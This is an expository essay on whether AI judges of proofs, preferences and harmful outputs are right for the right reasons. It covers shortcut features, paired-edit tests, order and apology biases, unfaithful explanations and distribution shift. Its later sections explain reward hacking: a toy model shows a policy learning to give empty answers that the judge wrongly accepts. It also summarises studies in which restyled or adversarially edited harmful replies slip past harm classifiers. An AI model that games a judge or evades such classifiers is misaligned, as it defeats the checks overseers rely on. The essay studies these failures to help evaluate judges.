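Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several research groups reported AI systems that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks in the same way to find out what such systems respond to. The 408 positive images came from an online collection, much of it copied from figures in scientific publications, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore correlated with the diagnosis, even if it had nothing to do with Covid.

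The networks used these differences as shortcuts. Maps of the image regions that most affected the output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid, while swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, but even that test could miss a shortcut, because patients' positions differed in a similar way in those images too.

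In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh treats this case as a failure of safety. Suppose a network correctly diagnoses Covid, partly because of how the patient was positioned. A patient with healthy lungs could easily have been in the same position, and the network might have given the same diagnosis. On this reading, the irrelevant feature matters because it would cause a mistake in a similar case. Testers can look for that mistake without first understanding how the network works.

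### Two kinds of change

The test starts with an answer that the judge has marked correctly and changes it in two ways:

1. Change only what makes the answer right. The verdict should change.
2. Change only features that have no bearing on whether the answer is right. The verdict should stay the same.

The first change tests sensitivity with the method held fixed, that is, whether the judge would have accepted the answer if it had been wrong and the judge had marked it by the same method. The second change tests adherence when the answer is right, since the judge should accept a correct proof in any font. When the answer is wrong, it tests sensitivity again, because tidying up a wrong proof should not get it accepted.

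Suppose a student has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and writes:

1. n² + n = n(n + 1).
2. The two factors are consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is even.
3. Hence the product is even.

This proof is correct. Changing the plus sign in the brackets to a minus turns the first line into n² + n = n(n − 1), which is false because when n is 3, the left side is 12 and the right side is 6. The other two lines can stay the same, and n² + n is still even, but the proof no longer shows it. If we also write each version as a plain paragraph, we have four proofs to mark.

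| Proof | Judge that follows the argument | Judge that responds only to layout | Judge that checks only whether the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, numbered steps | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Wrong sign, numbered steps | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Correct, plain paragraph | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Wrong sign, plain paragraph | Reject | Reject | Accept |

A test with only the first and last proofs would not distinguish the first two judges. The test of 1,000 solutions had nearly the same defect. To expose the layout judge, the testers could copy the tidy, correct solutions and put one mistake in each copy. The layout judge would accept them all. The judge in the last column would do just as badly if the copies' conclusions were still true. Changing the layout would not expose that judge, because its verdict would stay the same.

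The edits have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems could easily make. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes suitable edits, such as replacing "closed interval" with "open interval" or "irrational" with "rational" in a real proof. It also includes unaltered proofs, for which the right answer is "no error". Without these controls, a model that reported an error in every proof would look like an excellent critic. The models did worse on both kinds of proof as the proofs got longer. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) adds comments to wrong proofs that defend the faulty reasoning, which tests whether a judge checks the proof or relies on the comments.

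It can also be hard to decide how many marks to deduct for an error. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put errors into correct solutions to make 48 test items, each marked out of 7. The two human graders gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, although they agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the human grades. A test in which the judge decides only whether a proof is valid avoids some of this difficulty.

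### Why the test needs two scores

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the two halves of the test separately. S is the proportion of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the proportion of relevant edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, and neither takes account of what the edit did. A high S alone is therefore no evidence that a judge responds to relevant edits.

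Chen and colleagues measured both scores for seven judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled the 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and an edit counted only if the majority agreed on its effect. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They responded to 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

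These figures concern small changes to cautious sentences, and a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still be good at catching a wrong sign in a proof. But the human labels make the result more convincing, because "irrelevant" edits are surprisingly hard to write. The model that produced the edits padded some sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim. Chen and colleagues filtered these phrases out, but the three readers still disagreed about padding so often that Chen and colleagues excluded it from the scores.

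The same study also explains how shortcuts can survive ordinary testing. Simple rules based only on surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. One set, RewardBench, was designed so that the better answer was never the longer one, to prevent a bias towards long answers. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of the pairs.

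### Order and apologies

A judge that compares two answers should prefer the same one whichever comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on 419 pairs. MiniMax-M2.7, a recent model, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0%. The more accurate of the eight judges generally changed fewer verdicts, but all of them changed some.

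If one answer in a pair really is better, a judge that changes its choice when the answers are swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. MiniMax-M2.7 must therefore have been wrong in at least 7.35% of its verdicts over both orders. Its correct verdicts on the pairs where it changed its choice are clear examples of veritic luck, since the answers could just as easily have appeared in the other order. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because a language model can give different verdicts on identical inputs. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that when 11 judges repeated the same comparisons, three changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their verdicts and the rest changed almost none. Testers can separate the effect of order from chance by also running each pair twice in the same order.

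Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant mainly studied how judges decide which of two replies is less harmful. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge could easily treat an apology as a sign that a reply is less harmful. In one example, a user asks for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered reply begins with an apology for being unable to respond, then provides the tweets.

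The judges compared each reply with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points, Command R preferred the original by 49, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. This test exaggerates the practical effect, because a judge that rarely calls a tie can only base its choice on the apology. In a more realistic test, the two replies came from different models, and all of one model's replies began with the apology. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

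These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models. The study also found that judges that agreed more often with human labels were not consistently better at ignoring apologies and other irrelevant features, and this finding is more likely to hold for newer models. If most of the harmless replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the human labels by looking for apologies.

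### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Another way to look for shortcuts is to read the explanation given for each correct verdict. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 AI-written proofs and identify the errors in the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When a rejection counted only if its explanation also matched the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation. The average fall across the models tested was 12.3 percentage points.

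A judge that rejects a bad proof for a fault that isn't there is right by luck, at least if its explanation reflects what produced the verdict. It could reject a good proof for the same imaginary fault. Ordinary training can encourage this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a judge rewarded only for giving a flawed proof the right score can earn the full reward while inventing the flaws. They trained a second model to check the judge's criticisms and made that model's assessment part of the judge's reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the proof scores became no more accurate. The same model helped set the reward and measured the improvement, which is a reason for some caution.

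However, better explanations can accompany better verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and explanations. On 94 proofs that neither had seen in training, the judge trained on both rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, and the other rejected 67.3%. The difference is modest, given so few proofs.

Lai and colleagues tested judges on choosing between two replies. On one dataset, the share of correct choices with an unsound explanation ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 62.4% for RRM-32B. But Gemini 3 Pro had also written the reference explanations for that dataset and compared the judges' explanations with them, so its own low rate is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues compared judges' reasons with reasons written by human experts and found that the best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Each judge could list only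 five reasons, so missing some of the experts' reasons does not make its own reasons bad.

### An irrelevant influence that does no harm

A judge can use an irrelevant feature and still be right for the right reason, as a simple example from Vandenburgh shows. A model has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, which is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. The answer is always correct, because y changes z only when x is 1, and then only from 1 to 1.3.

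| x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The answer always equals x. When x and y are both 1, an accurate account of the calculation would include y, because y raised z from 1 to 1.3, but the model would have given the same answer without y. The model passes both halves of the paired test, and a belief based on its answer is safe despite the irrelevant input.

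A small change to the formula removes this protection. If the model calculated z = x + 0.6y instead, it would wrongly answer "1" when x was 0 and y was 1. An irrelevant feature is dangerous when it can change the verdict. A judge of proofs might give correct proofs a small bonus for tidy layout and still never accept a wrong one. That bonus wouldn't matter to someone who only reads the verdicts, but it might matter to someone who uses the scores as rewards, since 1.3 is a larger reward than 1 even though the verdict is the same.

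An explanation that mentions layout is therefore what Vandenburgh calls "defeasible evidence" of a problem, evidence that further facts can outweigh. It doesn't prove that the verdict was wrong or that the judge would have accepted the same proof with an error in it, but it does suggest which edit to try next. The mathematician can put an error in the tidy proof and submit it again. If the judge now rejects the proof and identifies the error, the remark about layout matters much less. Removing the tidy layout from the correct proof would be a weaker check, because the judge may have had two sufficient grounds for accepting it and would still have one left.

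### What a judge's explanation is worth

All this assumes that the explanation is related to what produced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with false labels. Six judges, all from 2024 or 2025, chose between two answers to a factual question or between two creative texts. The researchers labelled one item in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other as dating from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

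On the factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. On the creative texts, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. However, on the factual questions, 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 46% of Gemma-3-27B's did mention the dates. On the creative texts, these figures fell to 5% and zero, although the labels still had a large effect on both judges.

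One could defend preferring the newer answer to a factual question, because a reader who can't check an answer may reasonably expect one from 1950 to be out of date. That defence is weaker for a story. In either case, it doesn't excuse an explanation that leaves out a factor that influenced the verdict.

An explanation can also change when the verdict does not. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older software, and sometimes swapped the labels showing which was which. They found that explanations shifted to fit the labels, including when the judge reached the same verdict about the same two texts. They call this rationalization bias. It became much weaker when the judge first had to write notes quoting the source, then score the summaries from those notes without changing them. The verdict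 then depends partly on the notes, although a misleading label could still affect what goes into them.

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reason a person actually holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a bad one. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that this connection is missing in language models. In one software-tuning task, where models could observe little of what caused the results, they often chose changes that worked but explained them wrongly. In another, where they could observe more, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. Neither task involved judging, and two tasks cannot support a conclusion about language models in general, but they show that a correct explanation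 and a successful choice can each occur without the other.

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. An experienced mathematician may sense that a proof is wrong before finding the mistake, and may then name a different mistake from the one that first made them suspicious. This does little harm if the named mistake is real, because anyone can check it in the proof.

The same is true of a judge. Suppose it rejects the student's proof and says that n² + n does not equal n(n − 1). The mathematician can multiply out the brackets and know that the proof fails, whatever caused the judge to reject it. The judge's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its verdict, but it showed her where to find the error. An acceptance rarely helps as much, because an explanation like "Every step follows" does not point to a particular step, and she would have to go through the whole proof to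 check it.

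## What happens to a judge's verdicts when the cases change?

A judge can do well on every test its developers give it and still mislead its users, because the users may give it different cases. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases people use it for. Even if the judge stays the same, a mistake that was once a remote possibility may now be one that could easily happen.

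### When an error comes nearer

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* describes a detector that is good at telling Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. This hardly matters where SARS is very rare. But Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS and the detector would have given the same diagnosis. Like Henry among the barn façades, the detector is right about the case in front of it, but in surroundings where it could easily have been wrong.

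Vandenburgh uses a probability threshold to decide when an error is nearby, as in his causal account of safety. We treat the actual patient as a random draw from the local population and apply the threshold to the probability of the error, given the verdict. Suppose the detector diagnoses Covid in everyone who has Covid or SARS. If a hospital has 199 Covid patients and one SARS patient, someone with this diagnosis has a 0.5% probability of having SARS. If 50 of the 200 patients in a second hospital have SARS, the probability there is 25%. With a threshold of 5%, the error is nearby only in the second hospital.

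A hospital can estimate this probability by counting, as it can with Roush's conditions. But small risks add up, as they did for the host whose fifty guests might each drop out. Suppose the detector mistakes ten different diseases for Covid, and each accounts for 3% of its Covid diagnoses. Every disease is below the 5% threshold, but together they make 30% of the diagnoses wrong.

The obvious repair is to apply the threshold to all the errors together. A diagnosis is then safe whenever enough of the local diagnoses like it are correct, which is hard to distinguish from the detector being reliable in that hospital. The lottery problem also returns, because a one-in-a-million chance of winning is far below any practical threshold, so the belief that the ticket has lost would count as safe.

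### The share of right answers and the error rates

A shift can change the share of answers that are right, how often the judge makes mistakes, or both. Suppose the mathematician stops using her judge on routine exercises and has it search through an AI system's attempts at much harder problems. Only 5% of these attempts are right, compared with 60% of the test solutions. The table gives the results for 10,000 solutions. In every row, the judge accepts 95% of the right solutions.

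| Right solutions | False acceptance rate | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 5,700 | 80 | 98.6% |
| 60% | 10% | 5,700 | 400 | 93.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 475 | 190 | 71.4% |
| 5% | 10% | 475 | 950 | 33.3% |

The judge's error rates stay the same, but the share of accepted solutions that are right falls from 98.6% to 71.4%, only because more of the solutions are wrong. Its accuracy rises from 96.2% to 97.9% because it is better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, so a user who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement.

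If the harder problems also lead to subtler mistakes, the false acceptance rate may rise as well. If it rises to 10%, two in three accepted solutions are wrong. The likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to 9.5, so an acceptance is much weaker evidence than it was in the test.

A change in the share of right solutions is fairly easy to correct for. If a is the proportion of solutions that the judge accepts, then

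share of right solutions = (a − false acceptance rate) / (share of right solutions accepted − false acceptance rate).

In the third row, the judge accepts 665 of the 10,000 solutions, so a is 0.0665. The formula gives (0.0665 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.05, which is correct. Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges because it remains unbiased when the tested answers differ from those used to measure the error rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, confirmed this advantage. When the share of right answers changed, the formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the rival method was off by as much as 14. When the share stayed the same, the rival method was more precise.

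All this assumes that the error rates have stayed the same. Suppose the false acceptance rate has risen to 10% and the mathematician doesn't know it. The judge accepts 1,425 solutions. Using the formula, she would calculate that about 13% of all the solutions are right, when only 5% are, and that 88% of the accepted solutions are right, when only 33% are. She couldn't discover her mistake from the verdicts alone. She would need gold labels for some of the new solutions.

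### Over what range should we measure reliability?

The 98.6% figure comes from one set of test solutions. Anyone who calls the judge reliable is making a claim about a wider range of cases, and reliabilists have long struggled to say which range matters.

Part of the difficulty is the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of a woman called Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is one near the house. The process that led to her belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and hers belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves and, because the window is solid, of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. These types differ greatly in reliability.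 Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't settle whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman insist on a general rule for choosing the type, because without one it is easy to pick whichever type gives the answer one already wants. They compare this to explaining every horse race by saying the winner was "the suitable type" of horse. They consider rules drawn from common sense, science and context, and conclude that none works.

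After choosing a type, a reliabilist still has to decide which situations count towards its success rate. Conee and Feldman borrow an answer from William Alston, who counts a wide range of situations of the sort people typically encounter. For AI systems, that range may be too wide. An image classifier will confidently label almost anything, including pure static, so it is unreliable over all possible images. It can also fail on realistic ones. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues found that a classifier that recognised vehicles in ordinary positions misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet a similar system may be right nearly every time on the pictures people actually give it. If people can ever be justified in believing such a system's labels, reliability has to be measured over a smaller range.

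A user who sees only the verdict does the same thing whatever kind of proof the judge has read. If we tried to get the same result by describing the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the judge about short algebra proofs", nothing in her thinking would correspond to that description. And if we divided the process wherever its success rate changes, we would end up again with "believing the judge when it is right".

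We can't choose the smaller range for its good results either. Someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right, since 2 + 2 is also 4, but it would be absurd to call the method reliable over a range that contains only this problem. The range has to include a reasonable variety of cases, and we have to choose it before we see the score.

When assessing a verdict's reliability, it may be better to count inputs that resemble the actual one and outputs with similar content, whether or not the system was likely to receive those inputs. A defender of safety would instead count the cases that the system could easily have received. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. Accuracy was around 99% for lighter-skinned men, but as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women. A system that serves a whole population could easily have received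 a photograph of anybody. If all those photographs count, its poor results for darker-skinned women lower its reliability even when it is classifying a lighter-skinned man, although its success with such men is no accident.

This alternative is attractive for AI judges because the range around a tidy, correct proof would include the same proof with a slip in its fourth step, so a judge that responds only to layout would count as unreliable there. But it leaves out what the user can see. Suppose the proof drawn from the folder full of misquoted theorems, where the judge cannot detect the misquotations, is a short piece of algebra that quotes no theorems. If the mathematician can see this, the judge's record on similar algebra is the right guide. If she sees only the word "accept", she can't tell that the draw was lucky, so the judge's record on the whole folder matters to her. The best range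 for her decision therefore depends on both the case and what she can tell about it.

### New models and new questions

AI judges mark answers from models that developers replace every few months. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects judges trained for the job. They divided models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. The judges had to pick the right answer from pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

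Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when it assessed the stronger models' answers. The share of right answers can't explain this, because it was always half. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved the results by up to 7.6 percentage points. The reverse shift did less harm, as judges trained on the stronger models' answers did about as well on the weaker models' answers as judges trained specifically for them. Most judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models.

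In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined whether a judge's error rates stay the same when it marks a different model's answers. Fiedler used a statistic called J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a J of 0. The mathematician's judge has a J of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

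In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B performed about equally well on two models' answers, with a J of 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other. In biology, its J was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. The first model was better at biology by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put it 21.8 points behind. In mathematics, the same correction turned a virtual tie into a 5.7-point gap. A small difference between the error rates, or a small error in estimating them, can reverse a close comparison. Fiedler got better results by labelling a sample of each model's own answers, although even this exaggerated the first model's lead in biology.

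Some judges remain reliable when the cases change. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a study of AI systems that check computer-generated scientific images, tested whether a judge from the Seed family of models would favour outputs from its own family. The judge agreed with human experts on 94.3% of Seed outputs and 94.8% of the others. Replacing it with a judge from outside the project left the ranking of the models unchanged. However, the comparison with experts included only cases on which all three experts agreed, so it may have excluded the most difficult ones.

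A judge's training can also help with unfamiliar material without making the judge good at it. *RoboJudge* (2026) trained a model to assess AI-generated videos of robots and tested it on two outside benchmarks. On one, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for physical plausibility, and from 0.41 to 0.57 for how well a video matched its description. On the other, J rose from 0.06 to 0.09, which is still barely better than a judge would score by ignoring the video.

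*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports what looks like a dramatic failure when an AI judge was given new cases. The judge rated software quality from 1 to 5. Wahi refined its instructions on 15 software directories until 80% of its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings. With the same instructions, only 51.9% matched on the full set of 54 directories. If the judge still matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

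Much of this drop probably comes from overfitting. The instructions had been fitted to those 15 directories, so the judge should have done better on them even if the other 39 were of the same kind. Senior engineers rated the 15, but a model calibrated against their ratings labelled the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes. The drop therefore doesn't show how far the judge's agreement with people fell. Still, it shows that a judge's score on the cases used to improve it is a poor forecast of its score on new ones.

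### Judges of harmful outputs

A change of style can affect a judge's verdicts even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The four judges, all open harm-detection models, performed worst on the stories.

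| Judge | Harmful replies passed as harmless: original | Harmful replies passed as harmless: story | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 83% | 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 63% |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 93% | 91% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 92% | 90% |

LLaMA Guard 3 was about as accurate as before on the harmful replies, though it flagged three more of the harmless ones. WildGuard's overall accuracy was almost as stable, but only because it wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies, which nearly offset a sixfold increase in the number of harmful replies it passed. With only 50 replies of each kind, differences of one or two mean little, but the rise from 6 to 18 is harder to dismiss. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, so an unfamiliar style doesn't always make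 a judge less accurate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Researchers often use judges to measure how easily people can get chatbots to produce harmful material. The study identifies three shifts that could mislead these judges. Attempts to get round a chatbot's refusals can produce strangely worded replies, different chatbots write differently, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four chatbots. To compare attack methods and chatbots, they used 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. The four judges they tested were often close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

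This figure measures the judges' accuracy only on the chatbot replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This screening removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. Suppose a judge is right about all of 9,000 obvious refusals and 550 of 1,000 difficult replies. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but only 55% on the difficult replies.

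The screening may therefore explain part of the poor performance, and some evidence suggests it does. Even when the researchers asked for harmful material without trying to get round a refusal, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on one chatbot's replies and 58% on another's, so an unusual method of attack can't explain those results. The human labels also recorded whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request, not whether its instructions would work, so a judge with a stricter idea of harm would score lower on accuracy.

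The result still matters to anyone who counts flagged replies as successful attacks. In the study, people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmless, so StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of them. One attack method makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and nearly all of them fail. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless replies will add 100 false successes to the count. In one comparison, the method that seemed most successful became the least successful once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

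Sometimes the correct verdict changes while the reply stays the same. A detailed explanation of how a poison works might be unacceptable in a children's app but suitable for a service used by toxicologists. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new information or a different definition of harm. The judges could use new information, but they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with the standard of harm they already applied. Such a judge's error rates could stay the same under its old standard while it got many more cases wrong under the new one.

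No judge can withstand every possible shift, and Vandenburgh doesn't think knowledge requires it. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at zebras, even though a prankster could fool them with painted mules. On this view, a judge has to cope with the shifts that are likely where people use it. Eiras and colleagues also altered harmful replies to mislead the judges, and some of these changes made WildGuard classify all 50 as harmless. A researcher who uses WildGuard to sort an old archive that nobody has tampered with is unlikely to encounter such misleading replies. They are much more likely when a company uses it to screen a public chatbot, unless the company can stop users from influencing what the judge reads. They can also be likely when nobody intends to deceive the judge, if a developer trains a policy to earn its approval.

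## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy the judge?

Vandenburgh argues that a judge only has to cope with the deceptions that are likely where people use it. A person with a motive to deceive can make a deception likely. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* gives the example of programs that detect automated accounts on social media. Nobody can control what those accounts post, and their owners have a reason to learn how the detector works. The paper also mentions people who change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm will assess them, which needn't involve any deceit.

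Vandenburgh does not discuss AI systems trained on an algorithm's verdicts, but the argument seems to extend to them. Since training makes high-scoring outputs more common, any kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts tends to become more common too, even if nobody intends this and the policy doesn't understand the judge. An error that was a remote possibility when developers tested the judge can become likely because they trained a policy against that judge. Keeping outsiders away from the judge would not help, since the judge still has to evaluate the policy's outputs.

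Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. How likely it is depends on the judge, the system being trained and the problems it is given.

### Searching until the judge accepts

Part of the effect appears without any training. Suppose an AI system keeps making new attempts at a very hard problem until the mathematician's judge accepts one. One attempt in 1,000 is right. As before, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and its errors on different attempts are independent.

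- The chance that an attempt is right and the judge accepts it is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095.
- The chance that an attempt is wrong and the judge accepts it is 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998.

The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 4.5%. The judge accepts an answer after 48 attempts on average, but only one attempt in 1,000 is right, so the search nearly always ends with a mistake. Even if the judge accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, slightly more than half of these searches would end with a wrong answer.

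A long search doesn't make acceptance weaker evidence, because an accepted answer has the same 4.5% chance of being right after one attempt as after many. But a single attempt would probably produce no accepted answer for anyone to rely on, whereas a long search almost certainly produces one.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Training goes further than a search because it changes what the system will produce next. A toy model gives an idea of how quickly this can happen. The policy nearly always makes an honest attempt, and 20% of these attempts are right. The judge accepts all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones. But once in 10,000 times, the policy gives an empty answer, and the judge accepts 90% of empty answers.

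Let each training step multiply the frequency of each kind of answer by exp(0.1 × its acceptance rate), and then rescale the frequencies so that they add up to 1. The odds of an empty answer against an honest attempt grow at each step by a factor of

exp(0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2)) = exp(0.07) ≈ 1.07.

They start at 1 to 9,999, so the two kinds of answer become equally common after ln(9,999) / 0.07, or about 132 steps.

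| Step | Empty answers | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 26.9% | 18.0% | 10.9% |
| 132 | 50.7% | 55.5% | 9.9% | 50.7% |
| 200 | 99.2% | 89.4% | 0.2% | 89.4% |

The judge is the same in every row. At the start it accepts about one wrong answer in 9,000, so a tester who tried it on 1,000 of the policy's answers would probably find no false acceptances. Little changes for the first 50 steps. Then the judge's approval rate climbs quickly while the share of right answers falls almost to zero. Someone who watched only the approval rate would think training was going very well.

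The model leaves out the fact that honest attempts usually improve with practice. If the policy learned to solve more than 90% of the problems before empty answers became common, the odds would start to shift toward honest attempts. The model also assumes that an answer given once in 10,000 attempts has a small effect at every step. If each step uses 256 answers, an empty one appears only about once in 39 steps, and training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never gives. A policy may therefore never find a blind spot that would greatly increase its reward.

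### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for judges of chatbot replies. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained much smaller judges on its preferences between pairs of replies, then optimised replies against the small judges and used the large one to check whether the replies had really improved. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, in which the policy writes n replies and the small judge picks the one it scores highest.

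To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score R for best-of-n followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α is the rate of improvement at the start and β is the rate at which it wears off. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d. Larger judges, and judges with more training data, could bear more optimisation.

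Gao and colleagues blamed the fall in the true score mainly on replies unlike those in the judge's training data. In ordinary replies, greater length may be a sign of quality, but a policy optimized for length will soon write replies that are far too long. Length may also go with quality only because informative replies tend to be long, and then padding adds nothing. Simple noise can't explain the fall. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, both normally distributed, then a reply that scores two points above average has an expected true quality only one point above average, but higher scores still go with better replies. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the judge, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

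They also found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let σ be the spread in true quality among possible replies, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons behind the judge, and p the share of possible replies that would suit a given prompt. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

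σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

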